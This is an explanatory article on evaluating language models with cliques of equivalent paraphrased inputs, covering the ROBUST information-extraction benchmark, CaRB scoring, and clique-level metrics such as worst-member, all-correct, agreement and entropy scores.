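# Clique-based consistency: scoring language-model systems on groups of equivalent inputs

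## What is a clique of equivalent inputs, and what does average accuracy leave out?

Clique-based consistency is a way of testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tester gives a system the same question or instruction in several wordings and scores the outputs as a group. Most tests of language models instead use a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items with known right answers, which usually contains each question in only one wording. A grader (a rule, a program, a person or another model) marks the system's output for each item correct or incorrect, and the tester reports the share of correct outputs, called the average accuracy. Each item is scored separately and counts equally, so a system that gets 800 of 1,000 items right scores 80% whichever 800 they are.

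A single figure makes it easy to rank systems but discards information. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied methods from software testing to language systems, partly because one aggregate number makes it hard to work out where a model fails and how to fix it. When a test contains several wordings of the same question, average accuracy also leaves out which items belong together.

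### Paraphrase, equivalence and cliques

Grouping equivalent inputs requires a standard for sameness of meaning, and "paraphrase" is a loose one. Bhagat and Hovy (2013) explain in *What Is a Paraphrase?* that logicians reserve the term for sentences with exactly the same meaning, while linguists accept approximate matches, which Bhagat and Hovy call quasi-paraphrases. For example, saying that a school's buses "seat" 40 students each means nearly the same as saying that they "accommodate" 40, but "cram in" adds an opinion about the comfort of the ride. Bhagat and Hovy still count the "cram in" version as a quasi-paraphrase. Their list even includes "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube", which lead to different answers about who owns YouTube.

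Testing needs the strict notion of equivalence. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) define two sentences as semantically equivalent if a reader can infer each from the other, as with "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France". Equivalence also depends on context. The word "Paris" implies nothing by itself, but as a reply to a question about the French capital it means the same as the full sentence. Kuhn and colleagues wrote the definition for model outputs, but it also applies to inputs with one adjustment. Questions assert nothing, so the test for two questions is roughly that any correct answer to one would also be a correct answer to the other, whatever the facts were.

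Many sentence pairs that people call paraphrases fail this test. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a corpus whose annotators judged sentence pairs for both paraphrase and entailment. Of the pairs they marked as paraphrases, only 64% entailed each other in both directions. Another 28% had entailment in one direction only, and 8% had none, as when one sentence is about getting something and the other is about a higher chance of getting it. A test built from such a corpus without further checks would include sensible differences in output that look like inconsistencies.

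Mutual entailment is an equivalence relation. Every sentence is equivalent to itself. If one sentence is equivalent to a second, the second is equivalent to the first, and if the second is also equivalent to a third, the first is equivalent to the third. Mutual entailment therefore sorts sentences into separate groups, one for each meaning, and every sentence in a group is equivalent to all the others.

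In graph theory, a clique is a set of points in which every pair is joined by a line. If the points are inputs and a line means "same meaning", then a group of equivalent inputs is a clique, and each input is a member of it. The name, as applied to these groups, comes from ROBUST, an information-extraction benchmark introduced in *Preserving Knowledge Invariance* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Most later work uses other names. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "paraphrase sets".

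A clique of four members contains six pairs, and in principle a tester should check all six. In practice, testers check some pairs and infer the rest. Faghih and colleagues compare each new wording only with the original question, which takes three checks for four members. The other three pairs are also equivalent if any two wordings that match the original must match each other. That holds for strict equivalence, but small differences can add up under looser judgments, as in Bhagat and Hovy's chain from "slim" through "slender" to "skinny". Each step is small, yet "skinny" is much less of a compliment than "slim".

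### Two systems with the same accuracy

Five questions, each written in four wordings, make 20 test items in five cliques. Two imaginary systems, A and B, answer all 20. In the table, a tick marks a correct answer and a cross an incorrect one, with wordings 1 to 4 from left to right.

| Clique | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
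| 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| 5 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |
| Average accuracy | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All-correct rate | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Any-correct rate | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

Systems A and B have the same average accuracy. A benchmark with one wording per question would not separate them either, because each system would get four of the five questions right whichever of the four wordings the benchmark used throughout. The difference appears only when the tester scores by clique. The all-correct rate is the share of cliques in which a system answers every member correctly, and A is far ahead on it. The any-correct rate is the share in which a system answers at least one member correctly, and B is ahead on it because B answers every question correctly in at least one wording.

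*BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a benchmark for several kinds of consistency, illustrates the same problem with an imaginary model tested on two versions of ten items. The model gets eight items right in each version but misses a different two each time, so it scores 80% twice while contradicting itself on four of the ten items. System B also contradicts itself on 40% of its questions between any two wordings. From wording 1 to wording 2, for example, question 2 goes from incorrect to correct and question 3 from correct to incorrect. Each such change between two members of a clique is a flip, and these two flips cancel out in the average. System A has no flips.

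Being correct on average, as both of these systems are, is different from being consistent, which means that a system's outputs within a clique match one another. A third property is being consistently correct, which the all-correct rate measures. A consistent system can still be wrong. Jang and colleagues define semantic consistency as making the same decisions on semantically equivalent texts, and a system that names Lyon as the capital of France in reply to every wording of the question meets that definition.

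Agreement is how far the outputs in a clique match, whether they are right or wrong. A grid of ticks and crosses shows it only partly. In cliques 2 to 5, system B's outputs cannot all agree, because each clique contains both correct and incorrect answers. The four crosses in A's fifth clique could be one mistake made four times or four unrelated mistakes, so the grid doesn't show whether those outputs agree.

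The difference between A and B may not matter to someone who asks only one question, since a person who picks one of the five questions and one of its wordings at random has an 80% chance of a correct answer from either system. It matters when the person has prior evidence about the system. Suppose a benchmark has shown that the system answers a certain question correctly, and the user asks that question in other words. A will answer correctly, but B will do so only three times in four, averaged over the grid, so the benchmark result fails to hold for the user's wording a quarter of the time.

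System A's errors are also all in one clique, so whoever runs it can find out what clique 5 is about and send such questions to a person instead. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It points out that accuracy alone does not show whether an agent fails predictably on specific tasks or at random. B's errors are not confined to one subject, so its operator cannot avoid them this way, but asking again exposes them. In this grid, any rewording of a question that B got wrong gets a right answer, while A gets clique 5 wrong however the user words the question. But a person who asks only once never sees the second answer, and has little reason to suspect that "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", an example from Rabanser and colleagues, could lead to different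 results.

Inconsistent answers to medical questions may put patients at risk. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what they would do, most of them with help from one of three chatbots. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) all date from 2024. The messages were also similar but not shown to be equivalent, and we can't tell from the two conversations how much the wording mattered, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently on two occasions.

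### Repeated runs, attacks and contrast sets

That last possibility, variation between repeated runs of the same input, is a separate subject, but the variation can be large. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments, with ten runs for each of three questions. They then matched the themes from every pair of runs by meaning, so that themes that differed only in label would count as the same. Their measure, theme churn, is 0 if all themes match and 1 if none do. It averaged 0.765, which for two lists of five themes means little more than one theme in common. A model has much more freedom in summarizing comments than in giving a short factual answer, so we can't infer much about quizzes from this figure. Still, because repeated runs can differ this much, different outputs for two wordings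 are weak evidence on their own that the wording caused the difference. Faghih and colleagues try to remove the problem with deterministic decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next piece of text instead of drawing at random among likely ones.

Clique scores belong under what Rabanser and colleagues call "robustness", which covers rewordings among other things. They use "consistency" for repeated identical runs, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) follows the same usage. Their formula for rewordings differs from clique scores, though. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the original ones and caps the result at 1. If wording 1 in the grid is the original and the other three are rewordings, both systems get 80% divided by 80%, a perfect score. A tester who uses several wordings therefore also has to keep track of which outputs belong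 to which question.

Attacks also involve rewording, but the attacker chooses the words because they make the system fail. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes one method, "semantically equivalent adversaries". A program generates paraphrases of an input, discards any with a similarity score under 0.8, and selects the closest remaining one that changes the model's prediction. A different model would therefore get different wordings. A clique is the same for every system, because the tester fixes its members before seeing any output, and the members represent ways people might ordinarily ask the question. Faghih and colleagues exclude changes "designed to induce failure" for this reason. An attack may also abandon equivalence. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) notes that precise paraphrasing is difficult because most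 edits to a sentence change its meaning. Its attack instead adds a distracting sentence to the end of a passage, which leaves the correct answer unchanged but means the new passage is not equivalent to the original.

In a contrast set, unlike a clique, a good system must change its answer between similar inputs. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test items, usually changing the right answer. In one item, an officer's career follows a normal progression "once" NASA picks her as an astronaut. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. As with the all-correct rate, a model gets credit only if it answers every item in the set correctly.

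The two tests catch opposite faults. *Adversarial Examples* calls a model oversensitive if it reacts to edits that preserve the meaning, and overstable if it ignores edits that change it. Ribeiro and colleagues give two questions, "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?", that show why a clique cannot detect overstability. A system that ignores the word "accredited" can answer every rewording of the first question correctly and still get the second one wrong.

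Ribeiro and colleagues also use invariance tests, which are closer to cliques but allow more kinds of change. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the output. For example, if a customer tells an airline that it should be the first to fly to Cuba, and the tester changes Cuba to Canada, a program that rates the mood of the message should give the same rating. But the two messages have different meanings, so a program that extracts the destination should give different answers. Members of a clique have the same meaning, so they are equivalent for any task.

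## How did the ROBUST benchmark build and score its cliques?

ROBUST, the benchmark that gave cliques their name, tests open information extraction. In this task, a system turns a sentence into short tuples, each with a predicate (the relation) and its arguments (the things it relates). *BenchIE* (Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Sen. Mitchell, who is from Maine, is a lawyer", from which a system should extract (Sen. Mitchell; is from; Maine) and (Sen. Mitchell; is; a lawyer). The task is "open" because the system takes its predicates from the sentence rather than from a fixed list of relations. Other programs can use the tuples to fill a database or answer questions. Two sentences with the same meaning contain the same facts, so a good system should find those facts in both, even when the grammar differs.

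### How CaRB scores one sentence

A system outputs a set of tuples for each sentence, and the set may be partly right, so the grader has to give partial credit. Qi and colleagues took their original sentences and their grader from CaRB, a benchmark by Bhardwaj, Aggarwal and Mausam (2019). CaRB has 1,282 sentences from Wikipedia and the *Wall Street Journal*, for which trained crowd workers wrote the correct tuples, known as gold tuples. The grader, a program called the CaRB scorer, compares a system's tuples with the gold ones.

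The scorer first builds a table with a row for each gold tuple and a column for each system tuple. Each cell holds the pair's precision, which is the share of the system tuple's words that also occur in the gold tuple, and its recall, which is the share of the gold tuple's words that also occur in the system tuple. A word counts only if it occurs in the corresponding slot, so predicates are compared with predicates and arguments with arguments. If the two predicates share no words, the pair is not a match.

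The scorer then reduces the table to one precision and one recall for the sentence. For recall, it averages the highest value in each row, so a single long system tuple can cover several gold tuples. For precision, it matches tuples one to one, starting with the best match and removing each gold tuple once it is matched, so a system that outputs the same fact three times loses precision. F1, which most papers report, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R). It lies closer to the lower value.

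Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with "I ate an apple and an orange", which has the gold tuples (I; ate; an apple) and (I; ate; an orange).

| System output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (I; ate; an apple and an orange) | 4/7 = 0.57 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | 0.73 |
| (I; ate; an apple) | 4/4 = 1 | (1 + 3/4)/2 = 0.875 | 0.93 |

The second output omits the orange and still gets a recall of 0.875, because its one tuple shares three of four words with the gold tuple about the orange. F1 therefore measures word overlap, which can differ a good deal from the share of facts that a system got right. Gashteovski and colleagues found a worse case in a CaRB sentence about a senator who is confident he has enough votes to block a measure with procedural actions. A tuple in which he has "sufficient votes" and a nonsensical one in which he has "sufficient actions" both get a precision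 of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The scorer can also score good tuples too low. *CompactIE* (2022) describes a sentence for which one system's tuples were more complete than the gold ones but scored 39.7 out of 100, while another system's less complete tuples scored 62.0.

Even good human answers score well below an F1 of 100. When two of CaRB's creators annotated 50 sentences themselves, the crowd workers' gold tuples scored an F1 of 78 against theirs. A system with an F1 of 55 is therefore better than it appears.

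### From one sentence to a clique

Qi and colleagues dropped ten CaRB sentences that had no gold tuples and built a clique around each of the remaining 1,272. They generated the paraphrases with AESOP, a program that rewrites a sentence to fit a target syntax, an outline of the phrases the new sentence should contain. To choose the targets, they searched a large collection of paraphrase pairs for the two outlines most similar to the CaRB sentence's own. For each, they sampled five of the outlines that people's paraphrases had paired with it, favoring the more frequent pairings. This gave ten paraphrases per sentence.

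Many of the ten sentences resembled one another despite their different targets, so a program thinned them out using BLEU, a machine-translation measure of how many words and short word sequences two texts share. The program found the pair with the highest BLEU score and removed one of the two. If one was less than two-thirds as long as the original, it removed that one. Otherwise, it removed the one with more total overlap with the rest of the group. It repeated this until the group was small enough.

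An example in the paper's appendix starts with a sentence about a man who took command of his regiment in 1840 and held the post for nearly fourteen years. Of five paraphrases, the program removed two that were almost the same. One of the three it kept was "When he was 14 years old, he became a member of the regiment." That paraphrase overlaps little with the others because it is wrong, and a filter that favors low overlap will tend to keep such mistakes.

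Whether the sentences in a clique are equivalent therefore depends on the people who corrected them. A team of six computer science students fixed the grammar, replaced wrong phrases and rewrote any sentence whose meaning differed from the original. At least three people worked on each batch, and two experts checked a random 40% of it and accepted the batch only if more than 90% of the sample was right. As in Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase sets, each paraphrase was compared with the original sentence but not with the other paraphrases. A second team, of nine students, then wrote the gold tuples under the same system of checks. One person handled each clique to keep the facts the same across its sentences.

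The benchmark has 1,272 cliques, with 4,971 sentences and 16,191 tuples in total. A clique contains 3.9 sentences on average, the original and about three paraphrases. (Qi and colleagues give 3.877, the result of dividing by CaRB's full 1,282 sentences.) ROBUST has only 3.3 gold tuples per sentence, compared with 4.1 in CaRB, although the paraphrases should contain the same facts as the originals. With fewer gold tuples to match, a system's additional extractions are more likely to count against its precision.

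One of the cliques is about a politician named Watson. In the original he "has served as Minority Leader since elected by his caucus in November 1998". The first paraphrase moves the election to the front ("Since his election by his caucus") and the second puts it in a relative clause ("who was elected by his caucus"). Qi and colleagues show these gold tuples:

| Sentence | Gold tuples |
|---|---|
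| Original | (Watson; has served as; Minority Leader; in November 1998) |
| Paraphrase 1 | (Watson; has been; Minority Leader; since his election by his caucus in November 1998) |
| Paraphrase 2 | (Watson; was elected by; his caucus; in November 1998) and (Watson; has served as; Minority Leader; since then) |

The gold tuples follow the wording of each sentence, and the scorer compares a system's output only with the gold tuples for the same sentence. ROBUST therefore measures whether the system is right on each clique member, not whether its outputs agree with each other. Members of one clique can also require a system to extract different amounts of information. In the Watson clique, the gold tuples for the second paraphrase include the election as a separate fact, while the tuple for the original leaves out the caucus.

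### Scoring a clique by its worst sentence

For each clique, the tester runs the system on every sentence and computes precision, recall and F1 for each with the CaRB scorer. The three scores of the sentence with the lowest F1 become the clique's scores. This is a worst-member score, one of several ways to score a clique. Because the sentence is chosen by F1, its precision may not be the lowest in the clique. The tester then averages the scores over all the cliques.

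Qi and colleagues give the individual scores for one clique, whose sentences say that only a change of system, not Western money, can relieve people. The table below shows these scores for two extraction systems, OpenIE4 and SpanOIE, with an added row for the averages.

| Opening words of the sentence | OpenIE4 | SpanOIE |
|---|---|---|
| "They can be relieved only by …" | 0.486 | 0.597 |
| "Only a change in the system …" | 0.378 | 0.414 |
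| "Instead of pouring money from the West …" | 0.553 | 0.359 |
| "What can relieve them is only …" | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Average of the four | 0.384 | 0.382 |
| Worst-member score | 0.119 | 0.157 |

The last sentence determines the result for both systems. OpenIE4 extracted a tuple from it with "is" as the predicate, linking "What can relieve them" to the rest of the sentence. This is a fair reading of the grammar, but it scored only 0.119 because the gold tuples use "can relieve" and "cannot relieve" as predicates. A worst-member score depends on only one sentence in each clique, and here that sentence's score partly reflects the annotators' choice of predicate.

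Every F1 score in the results table equals the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall, whereas the definition suggests averaging each clique's lowest F1. For OpenIE6, 2 × 37.46 × 34.25 / (37.46 + 34.25) = 35.78, which matches the table. A harmonic mean of averages is never lower than the average of the harmonic means, so the average of the lowest F1 scores was probably somewhat below the published numbers.

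### Results in 2023

Qi and colleagues tested six extraction systems from the preceding decade or so. OpenIE4, ClausIE and OpenIE5 apply linguistic rules. RnnOIE and SpanOIE are neural networks trained from scratch, and OpenIE6 builds on BERT, an early pretrained language model. In April and May 2023 they also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, with ten worked examples in the prompt.

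| System | CaRB F1 | ROBUST F1 | Fall in points | Fall as share of CaRB F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE6 | 55.22 | 35.78 | 19.44 | 35% |
| OpenIE4 | 53.88 | 33.86 | 20.02 | 37% |
| OpenIE5 | 51.97 | 32.34 | 19.63 | 38% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 51.6 | 27.5 | 24.1 | 47% |
| RnnOIE | 49.36 | 28.99 | 20.37 | 41% |
| ClausIE | 45.51 | 29.57 | 15.94 | 35% |
| SpanOIE | 35.95 | 22.60 | 13.35 | 37% |

Qi and colleagues' abstract mistakenly reports a maximum drop of 23.43 in F1, and the published conference version repeats the error. In the results table, 23.43 is the drop in OpenIE5's precision. The largest F1 drop among the six systems is RnnOIE's 20.37. The drop for gpt-3.5-turbo, which is not one of the six, is 24.1, larger than the reported maximum.

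Qi and colleagues conclude that SpanOIE is robust to changes of syntax because it lost the fewest points. They suggest that its method, which classifies each possible span of words in a sentence, depends less on sentence form. But SpanOIE also started with the lowest CaRB score and lost 37% of it, a larger share than OpenIE6 or ClausIE lost and about the same as OpenIE4. Qi and colleagues also cite the clique about Western money as an example of SpanOIE's consistency, but SpanOIE's scores there range from 0.157 to 0.597, a slightly wider range than OpenIE4's.

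The six systems rank in nearly the same order on both benchmarks, and OpenIE6 is first on each. Only RnnOIE and ClausIE swap places, and they are 0.58 points apart on ROBUST.

The language model is the exception, ranking fourth of seven on CaRB and sixth on ROBUST. Its prompts may explain part of this, because the ten worked examples came from CaRB and probably resembled the CaRB test sentences more than the paraphrases. Qi and colleagues also found that the model's ROBUST score rose when the syntax of the examples was closer to that of the test sentences. *Mastering the Task of Open Information Extraction with Large Language Models* (Qi, Ji and colleagues, 2023) then used ROBUST as a source of examples. ChatGPT scored 49.1 on CaRB with three random examples, 52.7 with three chosen from ROBUST for similar syntax, and 55.3 with six chosen the same way, just above OpenIE6's score. These are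 ordinary CaRB scores, so they don't measure whether better examples also close the gap within cliques.

Few later papers report ROBUST scores. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) do so in *ADELIE*, for which they trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 83,585 examples of information extraction, mixed with general training data. Their best model scored 56.0 on CaRB and 39.2 on ROBUST with five worked examples, above OpenIE6 on both. The comparison with gpt-3.5-turbo, whose scores they took from the 2023 paper, is more informative. With no worked examples, a model from an earlier stage of ADELIE's training scored 52.3 on CaRB, almost the same as gpt-3.5-turbo's 51.6, but 35.3 on ROBUST against gpt-3.5-turbo's 27.5. The CaRB scores alone would have given little reason to prefer either model, although the difference in prompting makes the comparison uneven.

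*ADELIE* also includes two weaker models. Llama 2 without the additional training fell from 10.9 on CaRB to 0.2 on ROBUST, and Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow general instructions, fell from 32.5 to 11.0. The weaker of these language models lost a larger share of their scores, but this pattern did not hold for the six older systems. All of these models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

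### What the drop consists of

Qi and colleagues present CaRB and ROBUST scores as directly comparable, because both are on the scale of a single sentence. But some fall from CaRB to ROBUST was inevitable, because each clique includes the original CaRB sentence and the lowest F1 in the clique can't be higher than the F1 on that sentence. The size of the fall is informative, but it combines two effects. Paraphrases may be harder on average than the originals, and scores vary within a clique, of which the metric keeps only the lowest.

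An average over all the members would separate the two. With *O* for the average F1 on the original sentences, *M* for the average F1 over all members and *L* for the average of the lowest scores,

*O* − *L* = (*O* − *M*) + (*M* − *L*).

The first bracket measures how much harder the group is than the original, and the second measures how far the worst member's score is below the group's average. OpenIE4 and SpanOIE have nearly the same average over the clique about Western money. If the first sentence listed is the original, OpenIE4's fall of 0.367 splits into 0.102 and 0.265, so most of it comes from one low-scoring sentence, while SpanOIE's fall of 0.440 splits almost evenly, into 0.215 and 0.225.

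The main results table has scores corresponding to *O* and *L* but not *M*. Qi and colleagues plot an average over members next to the worst-member score for only one of the seven systems, ChatGPT, on 100 pairs of cliques. Without *M*, the table could show the same scores for a system that handled every paraphrase equally badly and one that failed on a single unpredictable sentence per clique. The first system would need practice with unfamiliar syntax, but no particular kind of sentence would explain the second system's failures.

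An earlier paper from the same group, *Syntactically Robust Training on Partially-Observed Data for Open Information Extraction* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, December 2022), gives an idea of the missing number. It introduced CaRB-AutoPara, a set of machine-made paraphrases of CaRB sentences. IMoJIE, a neural extraction system, scored 53.3 on CaRB and 51.1 on average over the paraphrases. If the six systems in ROBUST had also lost only about two points on average, nearly all of their drop would come from taking the lowest score.

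That comparison probably understates how hard the ROBUST paraphrases are. No human corrected the CaRB-AutoPara sentences, and a program derived their gold tuples from those of the originals. Processing reduced five paraphrases for each of 1,282 sentences to a set of only 2,269 sentences, and those that remained may well be the easier ones. *Syntactically Robust Training* also suggests that unfamiliar syntax can lower F1 by more than two points. It sorted CaRB's own sentences into five groups by syntax, and IMoJIE's best F1 was 55.3 on the group closest to its training data and 47.0 on the group furthest from it. Even if unfamiliar syntax lowered the ROBUST scores by eight points, variation within cliques would account for more than half of the drops of 19 or 20 points. Taking the lowest score in each clique therefore probably explains most of the drop, but the exact proportion can't be determined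 from the published figures, and part of the variation may come from the scorer and the gold tuples.

### Syntactic distance within cliques

If changes in syntax cause these systems to make mistakes, the systems should do worse on cliques with more varied syntax. To test this, Qi and colleagues measured how much two sentences differ in structure. They used hierarchically weighted syntactic distance, which *Syntactically Robust Training* had introduced, after fixing a fault that made it count repeated phrases more than once.

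The calculation starts from parse trees, diagrams that show how a sentence divides into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. A program cuts off each tree below its top levels, which leaves the skeleton of the sentence, and reads the remaining labels ("noun phrase", "verb phrase" and so on) level by level into a sequence. It then looks for runs of labels that occur in both sequences. The first run counts at its full length and each later one at a discount. The distance is

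*d* = 1 − (*l*₀ + α*l*₁ + α²*l*₂ + …) / *n*,

where *l*₀, *l*₁ and so on are the lengths of the shared runs, α is the discount factor and *n* is the length of the shorter sequence. A distance of 0 means that the skeletons match and 1 that they have nothing in common. Most ROBUST cliques have an average distance between 0.6 and 0.9, so their members differ in structure and not just in a few synonyms.

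Qi and colleagues write in their introduction that the variance of a system's scores within a clique grows as this syntactic distance increases, but in their detailed analysis they write that it decreases. They attribute the decrease to the low scores overall, which they take as a sign that systems do consistently worse on more varied sentences. That is possible, since scores that are all close to zero cannot vary much. But they don't say which statement is wrong, so the paper doesn't firmly support a link in either direction.

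Variance is a poor guide here because it is low even for a system that is consistently wrong. It can also make a large gap look small. In the clique about Western money, OpenIE4's four scores have a variance of only 0.027, yet the lowest is less than a third of the average. Qi and colleagues nevertheless take the slight variances in most cliques as a sign that the benchmark is internally consistent.

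ChatGPT's scores show a clearer pattern in their level than in their variance. *Mastering the Task* had ChatGPT paraphrase the sentences of 256 ROBUST cliques and used the paraphrases as a sample of the syntax it tends to produce. The further a sentence was from that syntax, the worse ChatGPT did at extracting its tuples. The paper averaged the results within five ranges of distance, which hides how much individual sentences depart from the trend. Still, the pattern fits IMoJIE's results on CaRB, where scores were also lowest for the syntax least like the training data.

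## How is a single clique scored?

In ROBUST, Qi and colleagues give a clique the score of its worst sentence. Other papers turn several outputs into one number with different formulas, often under the same name. For example, "consistency" is the share of matching pairs of outputs in one paper and a form of entropy in another. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, count the lack of unified metrics among the field's main problems.

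The formulas differ most in whether the tester needs to know the correct answer. Suppose a system gets the same question in five wordings and answers Paris, Paris, Lyon, Paris and Nice. Paris is correct if the question is which French city has UNESCO's headquarters, and Lyon is correct if the question is which has Interpol's. A clique score that uses the correct answer can differ between these two questions, but a score computed only from the system's five answers will be the same for both.

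### Scores that need a correct answer

Let *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ be the grader's scores, each between 0 and 1, for the outputs on the *n* members of a clique. The worst-member score is the lowest, min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). The clique counts as "all correct" if every score is 1, and as "any correct" if at least one is. The spread is the highest score minus the lowest, max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) − min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ).

If the grader marks outputs only right or wrong, these four scores contain only two distinct pieces of information. The worst-member score is 1 exactly when every output is right, so it equals the all-correct score. The spread is the any-correct score minus the all-correct score. It is 0 both for a system that is always right and for one that is always wrong, so another score is needed to tell them apart.

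With partial credit, OpenIE4's F1 scores on the four sentences in the ROBUST clique about Western money ranged from 0.119 to 0.553, a spread of 0.434. If a sentence must score 1 to count as correct, the clique fails both the "all correct" and "any correct" tests, because no sentence scored 1. At a pass mark of 0.1 all four sentences pass, and at 0.4 only two do.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) scored factual knowledge in both the all-correct and the any-correct way. Its test, ParaRel, consists of sentences with a blank for the model to fill, such as "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___". ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the relation between a series and its network or a person and their birthplace. The patterns for one relation, filled in with one name, form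 a clique. The sentences in some cliques are only roughly equivalent, because ParaRel accepts what Bhagat and Hovy call quasi-paraphrases, such as "was born in" and "is native to".

BERT-large filled in 48.1% of the facts correctly in the original wording. It got 65.7% right in at least one wording but only 29.5% right in every wording. For about 36% of the facts, whether the model answered correctly depended on the wording.

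Elazar and colleagues read the any-correct figure as the degree to which a model "has" the knowledge. This can overstate what the model knows when it chooses from a short list, because each extra wording gives it another chance to guess correctly. A system that guesses at random among four options gets at least one of five wordings right 76% of the time and all five right 0.1% of the time.

The spread can also be measured for units larger than a clique, as Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) do in *Beyond the Singular* for repeated runs of a whole benchmark. The best and worst runs of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were 18.6 points apart. Because the spread depends only on the two extreme values, a single unusual result can make it large.

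### Scores that need no correct answer

Without an answer key, a tester can still compare the outputs with one another. Elazar and colleagues take every pair of wordings and calculate the share of pairs with the same output:

agreement = matching pairs / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Five outputs make ten pairs. In the example, only the three pairs among the Paris outputs match, so agreement is 0.3. It is this low, even though three of the five outputs are the same, because each odd output matches none of the other four. BERT-large scored 61.1% on this measure, the highest of the seven language models Elazar and colleagues tested.

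A stricter score is 1 if all the outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. A more lenient one is the share of outputs that give the most common answer, which is 3/5 in the example. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, call this the maximum consistency rate and report it alongside the share of agreeing pairs. Their printed formula for agreeing pairs counts each pair twice but divides by the number of pairs, so perfect agreement would score 2. This is presumably a mistake, since they describe the result as a rate.

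Entropy, a measure from information theory, takes account of all the answers and how often each occurs. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the different answers, then

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

The entropy of a clique's outputs is 0 if they are all the same and log₂ *n* if all *n* of them differ, so a lower value means more consistency. Zhang and colleagues drop the minus sign from the formula so that higher values are better.

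Kuhn and colleagues introduced the use of entropy over the meanings of model outputs to measure how unsure a model is about a single question. They ask the question several times and add up the probabilities of outputs with the same meaning before computing the entropy. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 (using natural logarithms) if these count as three answers, and 0.33 if the two Paris answers are combined. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to cliques by counting how many outputs to paraphrased questions fall into each group of outputs with the same meaning.

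All the scores for the example clique are below.

| Score | If Paris is correct | If Lyon is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs correct | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Worst-member score | 0 | 0 |
| All correct | 0 | 0 |
| Any correct | 1 | 1 |
| Spread | 1 | 1 |
| Share of agreeing pairs | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Identical outputs throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the commonest answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.37 | 1.37 |

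Only the ordinary share of correct outputs changes. The last four scores can't change, because their formulas don't contain the correct answer. The worst-member, all-correct, any-correct and spread scores could change but don't, because the clique has at least one right and one wrong output in both cases. If the question were about the seat of the European Parliament, which is in Strasbourg, every output would be wrong, and the any-correct score and the spread would fall to 0.

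The scores that need no key also differ among themselves, as other ways of dividing five outputs show.

| Outputs | Agreeing pairs | Commonest answer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four and one | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Three and two | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Three, one and one | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.37 |
| All five different | 0 | 0.2 | 2.32 |

The share of the most common answer is the easiest score to explain, but it is the same whether or not the two remaining outputs match. Agreement and entropy distinguish these cases.

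Some scores also depend on the size of the clique. Zhao and colleagues define consistency as the chance that a model's responses match for any two of the paraphrases people could write of a question. If the wordings in a clique are a random sample of these paraphrases, the share of agreeing pairs equals that chance on average, however many wordings the tester uses. The other scores change with clique size, because each added wording makes it less likely that all the responses are correct, or that all are identical, and more likely that at least one is correct.

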